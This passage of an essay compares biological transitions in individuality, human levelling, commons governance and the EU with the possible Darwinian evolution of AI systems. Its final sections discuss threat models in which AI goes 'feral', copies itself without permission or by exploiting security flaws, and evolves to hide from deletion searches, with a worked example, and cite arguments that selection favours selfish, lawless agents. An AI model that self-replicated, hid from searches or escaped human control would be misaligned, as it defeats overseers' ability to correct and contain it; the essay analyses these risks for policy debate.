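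The absence of competition within a group is neither necessary nor sufficient for the group to be an individual. A female aphid can produce genetically identical daughters without mating, and these insects have no evolutionary reason to compete, but in many species they do little together beyond feeding on the same plants. In Rainey's experiment, selection acted on the wells of red and green bacteria while the strains inside them still competed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* notes that many authors use "organism" and "individual" interchangeably, which makes it easy to overlook the difference between a lack of competition and individuality.

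### De-Darwinization

When a collective becomes an individual, its parts undergo what Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinization." Selection can act among cells or bees only if they vary and reproduce independently. De-Darwinized parts lose some or all of that variation or independence, so they form a weak Darwinian population or none at all. *Design for an Individual* pairs this with an opposite change in the collectives, which begin to reproduce and to pass on differences that affect their success. Both changes happen by degrees.

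The single-cell bottleneck removes most of the variation among the cells in an animal's body, and the separate germ line removes most of their reproductive independence. Some of each remains, so tumours can still evolve.

Some worker insects have lost more of their ability to reproduce than others. Honeybee workers can still have sons, but fire ant workers have no ovaries, so they cannot compete to lay eggs even if their queen dies.

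Mitochondria have lost most of their genes. Human mitochondrial DNA has 37, while even the simplest free-living bacteria have more than a thousand. Genes in the cell's nucleus now encode nearly all the proteins a mitochondrion needs. But mitochondria still copy their own DNA, so they can compete with one another inside the cell.

### The ratchet

Once a collective feeds and protects its parts, they no longer need every trait required to live independently. Mutations that damage the unused traits do little harm and may save resources. According to the American Bee Journal, for example, honeybee queens lost the anatomy and behaviour for foraging and tending the nest as they stopped doing that work, while their daughters specialised in it and gave up most egg-laying.

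These losses are much easier to accumulate than to reverse. A honeybee queen that regained the ability to forage would still lack the wax glands to build a comb, so the first step back towards a solitary life would gain her almost nothing. A mitochondrion that escaped from its cell could not make most of its own parts.

Parts of a collective sometimes escape it, but they do not return to their ancestors' original way of life. Transmissible cancers and a clone of Cape honeybee workers both left the collectives they came from and became parasites of others.

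The ratchet also doesn't reliably stop cheating, because a part that cannot leave may still gain at the expense of the others. Mitochondria have not lived outside cells for more than a billion years, yet they still make some plants male-sterile.

### Cooperation and conflict on separate axes

In *Beyond society*, Queller and Strassmann (2009) suggest that the defining trait of an organism is near-unanimous cooperation among its parts, with very little conflict. In *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a news release about the work, Strassmann explains that the opposite of high cooperation is the absence of cooperation, not conflict. She and Queller therefore plot cooperation and conflict on separate axes, which gives four kinds of group. The examples below come from Queller and Strassmann's slides, *What is an organism?*, and from the news release.

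| | Less conflict | More conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **More cooperation** | Organisms: mouse, honeybee colony, slime mould, lichen | Societies: human city, legumes and their root bacteria |
| **Less cooperation** | Simple groups: aphid clone, cattle egrets and buffalo | Competitors: lions and gazelles |

Queller and Strassmann classify a mouse as an organism because its cells do different jobs for the same body and rarely compete. They count conflict among cells but not among genes, so their classification understates the conflict within a mouse that carries the *t* haplotype.

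A honeybee colony belongs in the same group even though its members' interests differ. *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) lists disputes over the ratio of males to females, which female will be queen and whether workers have sons. But the scheme measures actual conflict, which policing keeps low in a hive with a queen.

The slime mould *Dictyostelium* is a more debatable case. It fits Queller and Strassmann's definition of an organism, because some of its cells die for the others and kinship limits cheating in the wild, but it fails West and colleagues' test for a major transition.

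A lichen is a fungus living with an alga or a cyanobacterium that makes food from sunlight. Bourrat and colleagues note that neither partner can live alone in the places where lichens grow. The partners are unrelated and need not pass to the next generation together, but they cooperate closely with little conflict.

A city depends on a great deal of cooperation, for example to supply food and water, but Queller and Strassmann classify it as a society rather than an organism because it is "far too full of conflicts".

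According to *Beyond society*, an organism need not develop from a single cell, have close kin as parts or separate its germ line from its body, though these features help explain how some collectives came to have so little conflict. *Contextual organismality* objects that giving each group one point on the graph treats the group's unity as fixed, when ecological conditions can strengthen or dissolve it. For instance, a honeybee colony that loses its queen soon has far more conflict.

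### Whether peace can last without integration

The bobtail squid and its luminous bacteria are evidence that low conflict does not require deep integration. *What is the meaning of 'one'?* classifies their partnership as having close cooperation and little conflict, even though each squid starts life without its bacteria. Legumes, like the squid, sanction bacteria that they acquire from outside, but Queller and Strassmann consider that partnership a society because much more conflict remains. Sanctions can therefore replace integration, but not reliably.

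Parts that can still compete may start again when the restraint on them fails. Honeybee workers, for example, can start laying eggs after losing their queen, but fire ant workers are sterile and cannot. Integration is valuable because it removes some ways of competing, so peace no longer depends on the restraint working every time.

Okasha warns against treating intermediate levels of cooperation as steps towards a transition, because they may be stable in themselves. If so, a settlement could remain partly integrated without merging its communities or falling apart.

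A settlement whose communities mostly left one another alone would be a simple group, but simple groups are peaceful for reasons that may not apply to communities. Aphids in a clone are genetically identical. Cattle egrets eat the insects that buffalo disturb, and buffalo eat grass, so the two species have little to fight over. Communities with different values may still want the same land and energy.

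### The dispute over order

Policing may have created new individuals, or it may have evolved because selection was already acting on collectives. Okasha traces part of the case for policing to the biologist Leo Buss, who argued in 1987 that a transition succeeds only if selection among collectives outweighs selection among their parts. This typically requires policing or some other mechanism that restrains the parts or aligns their interests. *Cooperation and Conflict in the Evolution of Multicellularity* similarly argues that conflict among cells favours genes that reduce it, and that under some conditions these genes turn the group into a new unit of selection. In *The Superorganism*, Delaplane (2015) applies the idea to honeybees. In his account, mothers ate the eggs of daughters that tried to reproduce, and the resulting peace allowed stable altruism to appear.

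This explanation can become circular. Policing that lowers the fitness of the individuals that do it needs selection among collectives to evolve, as in Brandvain and Wade's model, so it cannot have made that selection possible. *Design for an Individual* compares the general problem to asking whether the chicken or the egg came first. Delaplane's account avoids the problem because a mother that eats her daughters' eggs benefits directly, whether or not her colony competes with others.

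Some collectives may have had no conflict to suppress at the start. Bourke accepts this for the first clonal groups of cells, but concludes that conflict and its control later became important in multicellular organisms.

Queller and Strassmann's scheme also allows the steps to happen in more than one order. They suggest that honeybee colonies developed from societies by reducing conflict, while *Volvox*, a green alga whose cells form a hollow ball, developed from a simple group by adding cooperation. Policing could have come early in honeybees and late or never in *Volvox*.

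### Ecological scaffolding

In 2020 the mathematician Andrew Black, the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat and Paul Rainey proposed ecological scaffolding as a way out of this circularity. In their account, the environment divides lower-level units into groups and makes those groups reproduce before the units have evolved any mechanism for it. Rainey illustrates the idea with bacteria in a pond.

1. The bacteria need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there only by attaching to a reed. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat.
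2. The reeds stand far enough apart to keep the mats separate.
3. A mat eventually becomes too heavy and sinks, which leaves its reed empty.
4. A cell from another mat reaches the empty reed and starts a new mat that resembles the one it came from.

The mats are now separate, and they reproduce and resemble their parents, so selection can act on them. The cells did not have to evolve a way to form or reproduce groups, because the spacing of the reeds kept the mats separate and cells moving between reeds started new ones.

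The 2020 model replaces the reeds with patches that contain a limited amount of food. Suppose that fast-growing cells use up a patch in 6 days and slow-growing cells in 12, and that cells can move to new patches only on day 10. By then all the fast-growing cells have starved, so slow-growing cells found every new patch, and restraint spreads without policing. But if both types shared a patch, the fast-growing cells would eat most of the food and both types would starve. The result depends on keeping the types apart, as a single-cell bottleneck does.

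On this account, cooperation and the control of cheaters result from selection among groups. Hammerschmidt and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because the life cycle they imposed on mats led one line to evolve a genetic switch suited to that cycle. This is evidence that scaffolding can work, but not that it began any transition in nature. Bourrat and colleagues admit that natural examples are hard to find, because a successful collective eventually stops needing its scaffold.

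*Design for an Individual* raises two further difficulties. The right conditions have to exist by luck, and the units may evolve to escape the grouping instead of supporting it, for example by dispersing more.

### When the scaffold disappears

An animal's cells stay together without reeds or separate patches of food. If scaffolding started the transition to multicellular life, something must have preserved its effects after the original conditions changed. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to find out when those effects can last.

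In the model, cells live on patches of food, and each cell either divides or leaves for another patch. In the simplest version, its chance of dividing is a fixed inherited trait. Selection favours an intermediate chance, because a line that always leaves never grows and a line that always divides dies out when the food is gone. The favoured chance is higher when patches contain more food. If the amount of food changes and then returns to its earlier level, the trait also returns to its earlier value, so the scaffold has no lasting effect.

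Doulcier and colleagues then let a cell's behaviour depend on how many others shared its patch. In this version a collective trait could survive the loss of the scaffold, provided that three conditions held:

- without the scaffold, both solitary and collective life are stable once established;
- with the scaffold, solitary life is unstable;
- the scaffold lasts long enough for the population to come close to the stable form of collective life.

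Bourrat and colleagues give an example with two kinds of food. Single cells can use the first, while the second supports faster growth but only for cells that act together. Switching to the second food is a disadvantage at first, so solitary cells never do it. If a scaffold removes the advantages of solitary life for long enough, the population evolves to use the second food. When the scaffold disappears, cells that begin to return to solitary life do worse than the rest. The population remains collective even though the same environment would not have made it so, a dependence on history known as hysteresis.

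Hysteresis would also let collectives spread beyond the places where they could have arisen. Doulcier and colleagues call those places of origin "Goldilocks zones" and conjecture that a few could have started transitions whose products later became common almost everywhere.

The dispute over order is narrower than it first appears, because Bourrat and colleagues agree that a collective must suppress conflict to survive without its scaffold. A new individual may therefore be able to form without policing but need it to stay together. Similarly, a settlement that began under temporary conditions, such as an even balance of power, would need to make leaving worse than staying before those conditions ended.

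### What the parts gave up

Animal bodies, complex cells and the most integrated insect colonies are among the collectives with the least internal conflict. They are also the best-known precedents for a pluralist settlement. But suppressing that conflict cost their parts most of their ability to live and reproduce alone, whereas a pluralist settlement is meant to preserve the independence of its communities.

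*The social organism* holds that an organism cannot belong to a larger whole as unified as itself. This definition would rule out a fully unified settlement made up of fully independent communities. Okasha finds apparent exceptions, such as the fungus in a lichen and the bees in a colony. He thinks it reasonable to reply either that these transitions are incomplete or that being an organism is a matter of degree. The second reply allows for a partly unified settlement. But definitions cannot determine how much independence communities would have to give up in practice.

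Rainey considers what it would take to turn groups of people into individuals, setting ethical objections aside. A government could assign people to groups, forbid them to migrate or have children outside their group, and let only successful groups divide into new ones. He thinks this would work only while the government kept enforcing it, because people could gain by breaking the rules. That would change if each group had a single reproductive lineage, like a queen bee's, but he considers this an infinitely remote possibility. Selection among such groups would de-Darwinize their members, which he calls "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people today. He thinks a union between humans and AI devices is much more likely.

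A settlement would need its communities to lose only the means of conquest and runaway expansion, while keeping the ability to feed, govern and defend themselves. But under the biological ratchet, parts can lose any trait that the collective makes unnecessary, whether or not they ever used it to compete. Communities that relied on a settlement for food or defence could similarly lose the ability to provide these themselves, unless they deliberately maintained it.

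## Human societies as an intermediate case

People cooperate in groups far larger than any beehive, yet almost any adult can have children, and most can move between groups. Human societies may therefore be better precedents for a pluralist settlement than bodies or insect colonies.

### Whether people have undergone a transition

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed the change from primate societies to human societies with language as the eighth and last major transition. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes critics' objection that this change created no new individual. Some who count the change as a major transition reply that society itself is becoming the new individual.

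*Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) compares human history with the evolution of bodies and insect colonies on three measures. The first is size. Early foragers lived in bands of 25 to 40 people. The Mesopotamian city of Uruk had about 40,000, the first Persian empire at least 17 million, and China more than a billion by 1982. The second is specialisation, which rose from two to four roles among early foragers to more than 60 occupations in ancient Egypt and 5,412 on a current American list. The third is whether members can survive apart from the group. A small group of foragers could leave and start a new band because each had most of the necessary skills, but a small group of city dwellers could not.

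The first measure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Carmel follows only the largest society of each period and ignores collapses, so his series can only rise. He also has no data on how often small groups broke away in the distant past, and infers the third measure from the division of labour.

In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) argue that groups increasingly hold the information people need to survive, and that the cultural group is replacing the individual as the main unit of human evolution. People inherit genes from their parents, they note, but also language, skills and institutions from one another. Culture can spread faster than genes, because a person can learn something and pass it on within seconds, while a human generation takes two or three decades. Culture can also solve a problem before genes do. Caesarean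 sections, for example, save mothers and babies that natural selection would once have removed, but they require hospitals and medical schools, which no individual can supply. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* says that in the far future this shift could produce "superorganisms" that evolve mainly through culture.

The biologist Stephen Stearns was more doubtful in his 2007 article, *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition*. Waring and Wood report two of his reasons: migration mixes the genes of different groups, and trade makes groups depend on one another. Both weaken the genetic selection among groups needed to complete a transition.

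Part of this objection doesn't apply to culture. Migrants bring their genes with them but may adopt local customs, and *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* explains how conformity and the punishment of rule-breakers can keep groups different despite migration. However, the groups can't become new individuals unless they also reproduce.

In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) doubts that societies reproduce often enough to give selection among them many variants to act on. They mostly persist or grow, as a clone of aspen trees does when it spreads over a hillside, and seldom produce many daughter societies. He adds that people belong to families, professions and religions that cut across one another, whereas a liver cell belongs to one liver in one body. People can also change jobs, and there is little evidence that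 they have lost physical parts as mitochondria lost genes.

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, treats reproduction as the central objection to a human major transition and examines two attempts to avoid it. One treats a set of traditions, such as all the skills needed to hunt large game, as the new individual. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are features of people or groups, more like traits than organisms. The other starts from forager groups, but bands exchange members too freely to be separate units, and larger groups that share a language are too loosely organised to act as one.

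These objections rule out human societies as a major evolutionary transition under the narrower definition. People still reproduce separately, and their societies rarely reproduce. Waring and Wood may be right that people increasingly depend on their groups, but that is a different change from the one this definition requires. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) brought together much of the recent work in favour of a human transition, but even they describe the field as "still largely speculative".

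Carmel predicts that societies will control their members more tightly as they become more integrated, which matters for a settlement whether or not a transition is under way. Nejad Kourki doubts that this is inevitable, citing David Graeber and David Wengrow's argument that some early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine organised complex social life without as much control from above. If they are right, people can cooperate on a large scale without giving up as much independence as cells did.

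### Levelling in foraging bands

In a chimpanzee group, the strongest males usually dominate the rest. Many foraging bands have no such dominant members. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm examined reports on 48 small-scale societies and argued that their members deliberately prevented domination by forming coalitions against anyone who attempted it. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers together dominate the would-be leader.

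The coalition usually starts by criticising or ridiculing someone who gives orders, then ignores him. If he persists, they may move away without him or expel him, and in extreme cases they kill him. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, the anthropologist Richard Lee found that people belittled the meat a successful hunter brought home. One man told him that a proud hunter comes to think of himself as a chief and may one day kill somebody, so they mock his catch to make him gentle.

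Levelling, like policing in a beehive, does not depend on one strong enforcer, but it protects the members' equality rather than a queen's privileges. Weapons probably helped, because several people with spears or poisoned arrows can kill even the strongest man.

Boehm collected his incidents from the work of ethnographers who mostly had not set out to record them, so the incidents show that levelling happens but not how often it happens or fails. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten argued in 1994 that the coalition may be unnecessary, because a band can stay equal without acting together if each member resists being dominated. Boehm's account also concerns political equality mainly among adult men, and covers how men treated women in less detail.

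Recent foragers may also be poor guides to earlier ones, because many live on land that farmers did not want. Carmel notes that larger, partly settled and unequal societies also existed before farming, particularly where food was plentiful. Levelling may work best where nobody can store much wealth and anyone can leave. It also requires the coalition to remain stronger than its strongest member, which is harder to guarantee among AI-empowered communities than among individuals armed with spears.

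### Experiments on punishment

Levelling is dangerous for those who take part, and anyone who stays out still benefits. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would punish under such conditions in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). They put 240 students into anonymous groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. Every unit a student contributed to a common project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 units but the contributor got back only 0.4.

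If all four students contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 units. If one contributed nothing while the others gave everything, the free-rider ended with 44 and the others with 24. In some rounds, students could then punish one another. Each unit a punisher spent took three from the target, so the others could remove the 12 units gained by free-riding by spending 4 between them.

Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that no two students met twice. A punisher therefore could not benefit if the target behaved better afterwards. Even so, 84 per cent of students punished at least once. In the last of six rounds without punishment, about 59 per cent contributed nothing. In the last of six rounds with it, about 78 per cent contributed at least 15 of their 20 units.

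Punishment worked much less well in some other places. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter's *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008) reports a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. When participants could punish, average contributions ranged from 5.7 of 20 units in Athens to 18 in Boston.

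The difference came largely from whom participants punished. In some cities they punished almost only free-riders, while in others they punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher about as heavily as those who had contributed less. Some of this punishment of contributors may have been revenge by free-riders who guessed which members had punished them. Punishing contributors was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against things like tax evasion, although one group of students per city is a small basis for comparing countries.

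Open retaliation is more damaging still. In a 2008 experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis, participants who had been punished could punish back. They retaliated against about a quarter of punishments, others became less willing to punish free-riders, and groups earned less than groups without any punishment. Powerful communities would usually know who had punished them and could strike back, so this experiment is closer to their situation than Fehr and Gächter's. None of the three experiments gave any participant more power to punish than the others.

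### Rules for sharing a resource

People outside the laboratory rarely leave punishment to individual anger. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries, and compared them with others that had failed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight design principles that the lasting arrangements had in common:

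1. The boundaries of the resource, and of the group entitled to use it, are clear.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what members take is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are themselves users or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness and number of offences.
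6. Members have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the group's right to make its own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, groups organise in several layers.

The Swiss village of Törbel illustrates several of them. A rule dating from 1517 allowed each villager to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he could feed through the winter, so he could not enlarge his share just by grazing more animals. Neighbours could easily check his winter hay. The official who caught offenders kept half of each fine, so he benefited directly from policing, as a queen wasp does when she eats her daughters' eggs.

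Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies that had tested the eight principles, in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They found good support for the principles overall, but split three of them in two. For example, they separated clear boundaries around the users from clear boundaries around the resource, because a fishing village may know who its members are but not where the fish go. Most of the evidence comes from case studies, in which cause and effect are hard to separate. Communities whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to adopt good rules and to look after a forest.

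In *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (2013), the biologist David Sloan Wilson, Ostrom and Cox argued that the principles follow from the conflict between selection within groups and selection between them, and should work for almost any group. In *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (2024), Wilson illustrates this conflict with the animal breeder William Muir's experiment on caged hens. When Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, he was selecting bullies that suppressed their cage-mates' laying, and after five generations egg production had plummeted. Production rose by 160 per cent when he instead bred from all the hens in the best cages.

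On this view, Ostrom's principles affect people much as Muir's breeding affected his hens. Fair shares and a say in the rules leave members little to gain at one another's expense, and monitoring and penalties deal with those who still try, so members can do well mainly by helping the group do well.

The derivation explains persuasively why the principles work, but it is less persuasive about where they came from. Ostrom found the principles first, and the theory was fitted to them afterwards. Villagers can also adopt a good rule because they expect it to help, without any worse-governed village dying out. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the same reasoning to companies that employ AI systems, treating Ostrom's principles as rules that align the interests of people and machines with the firm's. This framework is theoretical, and most of the evidence for the principles still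 comes from farmers, fishers and foresters.

### Groups made of groups

A group can follow the first seven principles and still fight its neighbours. Wilson warns that selection among groups may produce impressive cooperation within groups and warfare between them. The eighth principle addresses this through nested governance, in which groups belong to a larger group. Each group runs its own affairs, and the larger group handles only the matters they share. Wilson, Ostrom and Cox argue that relations among groups need the same principles as relations among people.

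Irrigation associations in the northern Philippines, called *zanjeras*, show how local groups can govern themselves within a larger federation. Ostrom describes a federation of nine of them that jointly maintained a dam of brush, sand and rock across the Bacarra-Vintar River. Floods destroyed it often, sometimes several times a year, and no association could rebuild it alone. Each supplied labour and materials for the dam but managed its own canals and members.

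Within many *zanjeras*, each farmer had plots in several parts of the irrigated land, some near the water source and some far from it. In a dry year, the association could stop watering the most distant section, so that everyone lost part of their crop instead of a few farmers losing everything. This layout fixed the farmers' shares and made their harvests rise and fall together. Communities that already hold separate territories could not easily copy it.

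A pluralist settlement would also be a group of groups, but Ostrom's groups usually had a government above them that kept the peace. The members of an international order have no such government and may differ greatly in power.

### The European Union and its strongest members

The European Union is a test of whether nested governance can restrain powerful members. Its countries keep their own governments, languages and armies but accept common rules in areas such as trade, budgets and fishing. It uses all three levers: shared fate, policing and fixed shares.

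EU countries depend on one another economically through the single market and, for most of them, a common currency. This gives each country a reason to care whether the others prosper, but it can also protect a reckless one, because the closer the ties, the harder it is for the others to let it suffer the consequences of its actions. When Greece came close to default in 2010, other euro countries lent it tens of billions of euros, partly because a default would have damaged their own banks.

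Policing was weakest where the members had to judge one another. The countries that share the euro had agreed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 per cent of national output, and persistent offenders could be fined. Germany had pressed hardest for this rule, but by 2003 Germany and France were both breaking it. The European Commission, the Union's executive, recommended a step that could have led to fines, but the member countries' finance ministers, who had the power to decide, suspended the procedure instead. The Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004 but could not make the ministers adopt the Commission's recommendation. In 2005 the governments loosened the rule, and neither country paid a fine.

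Strength does not fully explain this leniency. In 2016, the ministers also set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. A minister voting on another country's punishment may later need leniency for their own, so even the weaker members have a reason to be lenient.

Fishing provides the clearest example of fixed shares. Since 1983, each country has been entitled to a set percentage of the permitted catch of each shared stock. In Frank's model, fixed shares remove any reason to compete, yet for years ministers often set the total catch above what scientists advised. On paper, the shares stopped countries from taking one another's fish, but countries could still all catch more at the expense of future catches, a possibility the model leaves out.

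The shares also mean little if a country does not enforce them on its own boats. For years, France failed to stop its fishers from landing and selling undersized fish. The Court of Justice ruled against it in 1991, and in 2005 ordered it to pay 20 million euros, plus nearly 58 million for every further six months of non-compliance. France was one of the Union's most powerful members in both disputes, but this time judges set the penalty, and French ministers could not bargain it away.

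Even so, the judges needed 14 years, and they could not collect the money by force. A member that no longer values the Union can leave it, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. The Union is also poor evidence that common rules prevent conquest, since most of its members belong to NATO and have long relied on the United States for part of their defence.

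## Whether AI systems and their communities evolve in the relevant sense

Bottlenecks, policing and fair meiosis change which variants leave descendants, so they work only where units vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Human societies meet these conditions poorly because they rarely reproduce. Software is far easier to copy than a society, so powerful AI could bring Darwinian evolution to AI systems, to combinations of people and AI, or to whole communities.

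### Why AI systems might evolve

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, makes an influential argument that AI systems will evolve. Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armed forces may weaken safety measures until selection, rather than the designers' intentions, determines what AI systems are like. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision, will probably have no motive to cooperate with people.

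Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more. If rivals copy the more profitable design, the weaker rule spreads, though nobody intended to make AI lawless. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AI could pass in minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

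*The Selfish Machine?* (2024), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, objects that in this story people still decide which designs to copy. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection. But evolution can be more or less Darwinian, they argue, and it becomes less so as intelligent planners direct more of it. Developers can choose obedient systems much as farmers chose docile cattle, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI could gravely endanger human societies if it "went feral", reproducing without human supervision.

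### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Szathmáry, who co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The article distinguishes two settings in which AI systems could evolve. In a "breeder" setting, people decide what counts as success and control what is copied, as engineers do when they test many versions of a prompt and keep the best. In an "ecosystem" setting, success depends on an open environment and human control erodes.

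In Tierra, a contained, simulated ecosystem, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It has produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and deception. Such behaviour needs little intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself.

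Müller and colleagues do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers who selected cows for milk did not make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is the advantage that allows people to keep control.

Attempts to remove escaped AI could also make the problem worse, as antibiotics do when they leave resistant bacteria alive. Suppose a million copies of an AI system are running without permission, and 1,000 of them have an inherited trait that helps them hide. Each search deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait.

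| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After one search | 9,990 | 500 | 5% |
| After two | 100 | 250 | 71% |
| After three | 1 | 125 | 99% |

The searches have removed nearly everything, but if the survivors can copy themselves, the population that grows back will be much harder to find. AI might also adapt faster than bacteria. It could pass on improvements acquired during use. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might identify abilities it lacks and add code for them, as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages.

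For these reasons, the three authors want the reproduction of AI to remain under "absolute and complete" centralised human control, according to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In the same release, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolvable AI replaces or at least dominates humans. Under the narrower definition, replacement would not be a major transition, because no units would have combined into a larger one.

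### Whether current AI is domesticated

Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS and at greater length in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He agrees that feral AI would be dangerous but denies that current methods are bringing it close. One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the new version. Müller and colleagues see it as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

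The two sides also disagree about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think that so many users, each selecting for something different, resemble an ecology more than a farm. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of separate breeders who shaped medieval crops and dogs. He expects their varied preferences to make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type. He accepts that some users will select for addictive or malicious systems, but he attributes that harm to human intentions, as with cigarettes.

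This reply works better against convergence than against escape, because a single breeder who selects for evasion could start a feral lineage even if most breeders want docile AI. Boudry's comparison with chess programs is even less convincing. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control, but a program that can only choose chess moves has no means of escape.

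Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Domesticated animals and plants offer a precedent for the escape. The review *Getting Back to Nature* notes that they return to the wild even though domestication can make them less able to thrive there. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs remain friendlier to people than wolves are. Escaped AI might likewise keep some of its trained docility, at least until selection removed it.

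*Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) answers with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It argues that because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst that experts consider possible. But because the declaration refers to cost-effective measures, it supports inexpensive precautions more clearly than absolute central control of copying, which would require an authority close to the one a pluralist settlement is supposed to avoid.

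Müller and colleagues' other arguments depend less on this principle. One is that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, and copying alone does not make a Darwinian population.

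The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Boudry supports the proposed measures against self-replicating AI and thinks such agents should probably be banned. The remaining dispute is over how near the danger is, and neither side offers a way to measure that.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to supply one. They would have regulators ask of each AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" The answer would depend on five properties:

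- whether the system can start new copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it can vary, for instance by rewriting its own instructions or merging with another model;
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection;
- whether it can reach the outside world, through a web browser or rented computers, for example.

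Rana and Singh propose that developers of powerful agents keep records of descent for every part that can be inherited and be able to revoke any variant. They also propose that no agent should obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. These rules are mostly prohibitions, and they set no measurable threshold for how much inherited variation is too much. Still, they show that a system's surroundings matter as much as the system itself. The same language model could be harmless in a chat window but part of an evolving population if it had memory, tools and a way to start copies of itself.

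### Evolution in a simulated market

Until recently, few experiments bore directly on the dispute. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports one. Each run had 20 agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

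An agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, it lost nothing for a wrong answer but paid 1 unit for each token it wrote. Tokens are short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words. When an agent went bankrupt, the program removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors, and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt for a replacement. For comparison, the team ran a version without money in which the program replaced two random agents each round. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

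| | Fined for errors | Charged for tokens | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding lineages left, of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The payments show how strong the selection was. An agent that was right 37 per cent of the time earned 100 units a round but lost an average of 315 in fines, so it would go bankrupt in about five rounds. An agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent broke even only if it wrote no more than 100 tokens, and at the end the average agent was still losing 60 units a round.

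Accuracy collapsed in that second market even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. The model solves arithmetic better when it writes out its working, and selection for short answers removed that reasoning. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The agents could not have planned this, since they had no memory and never learned the payment rule or how well they had done. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

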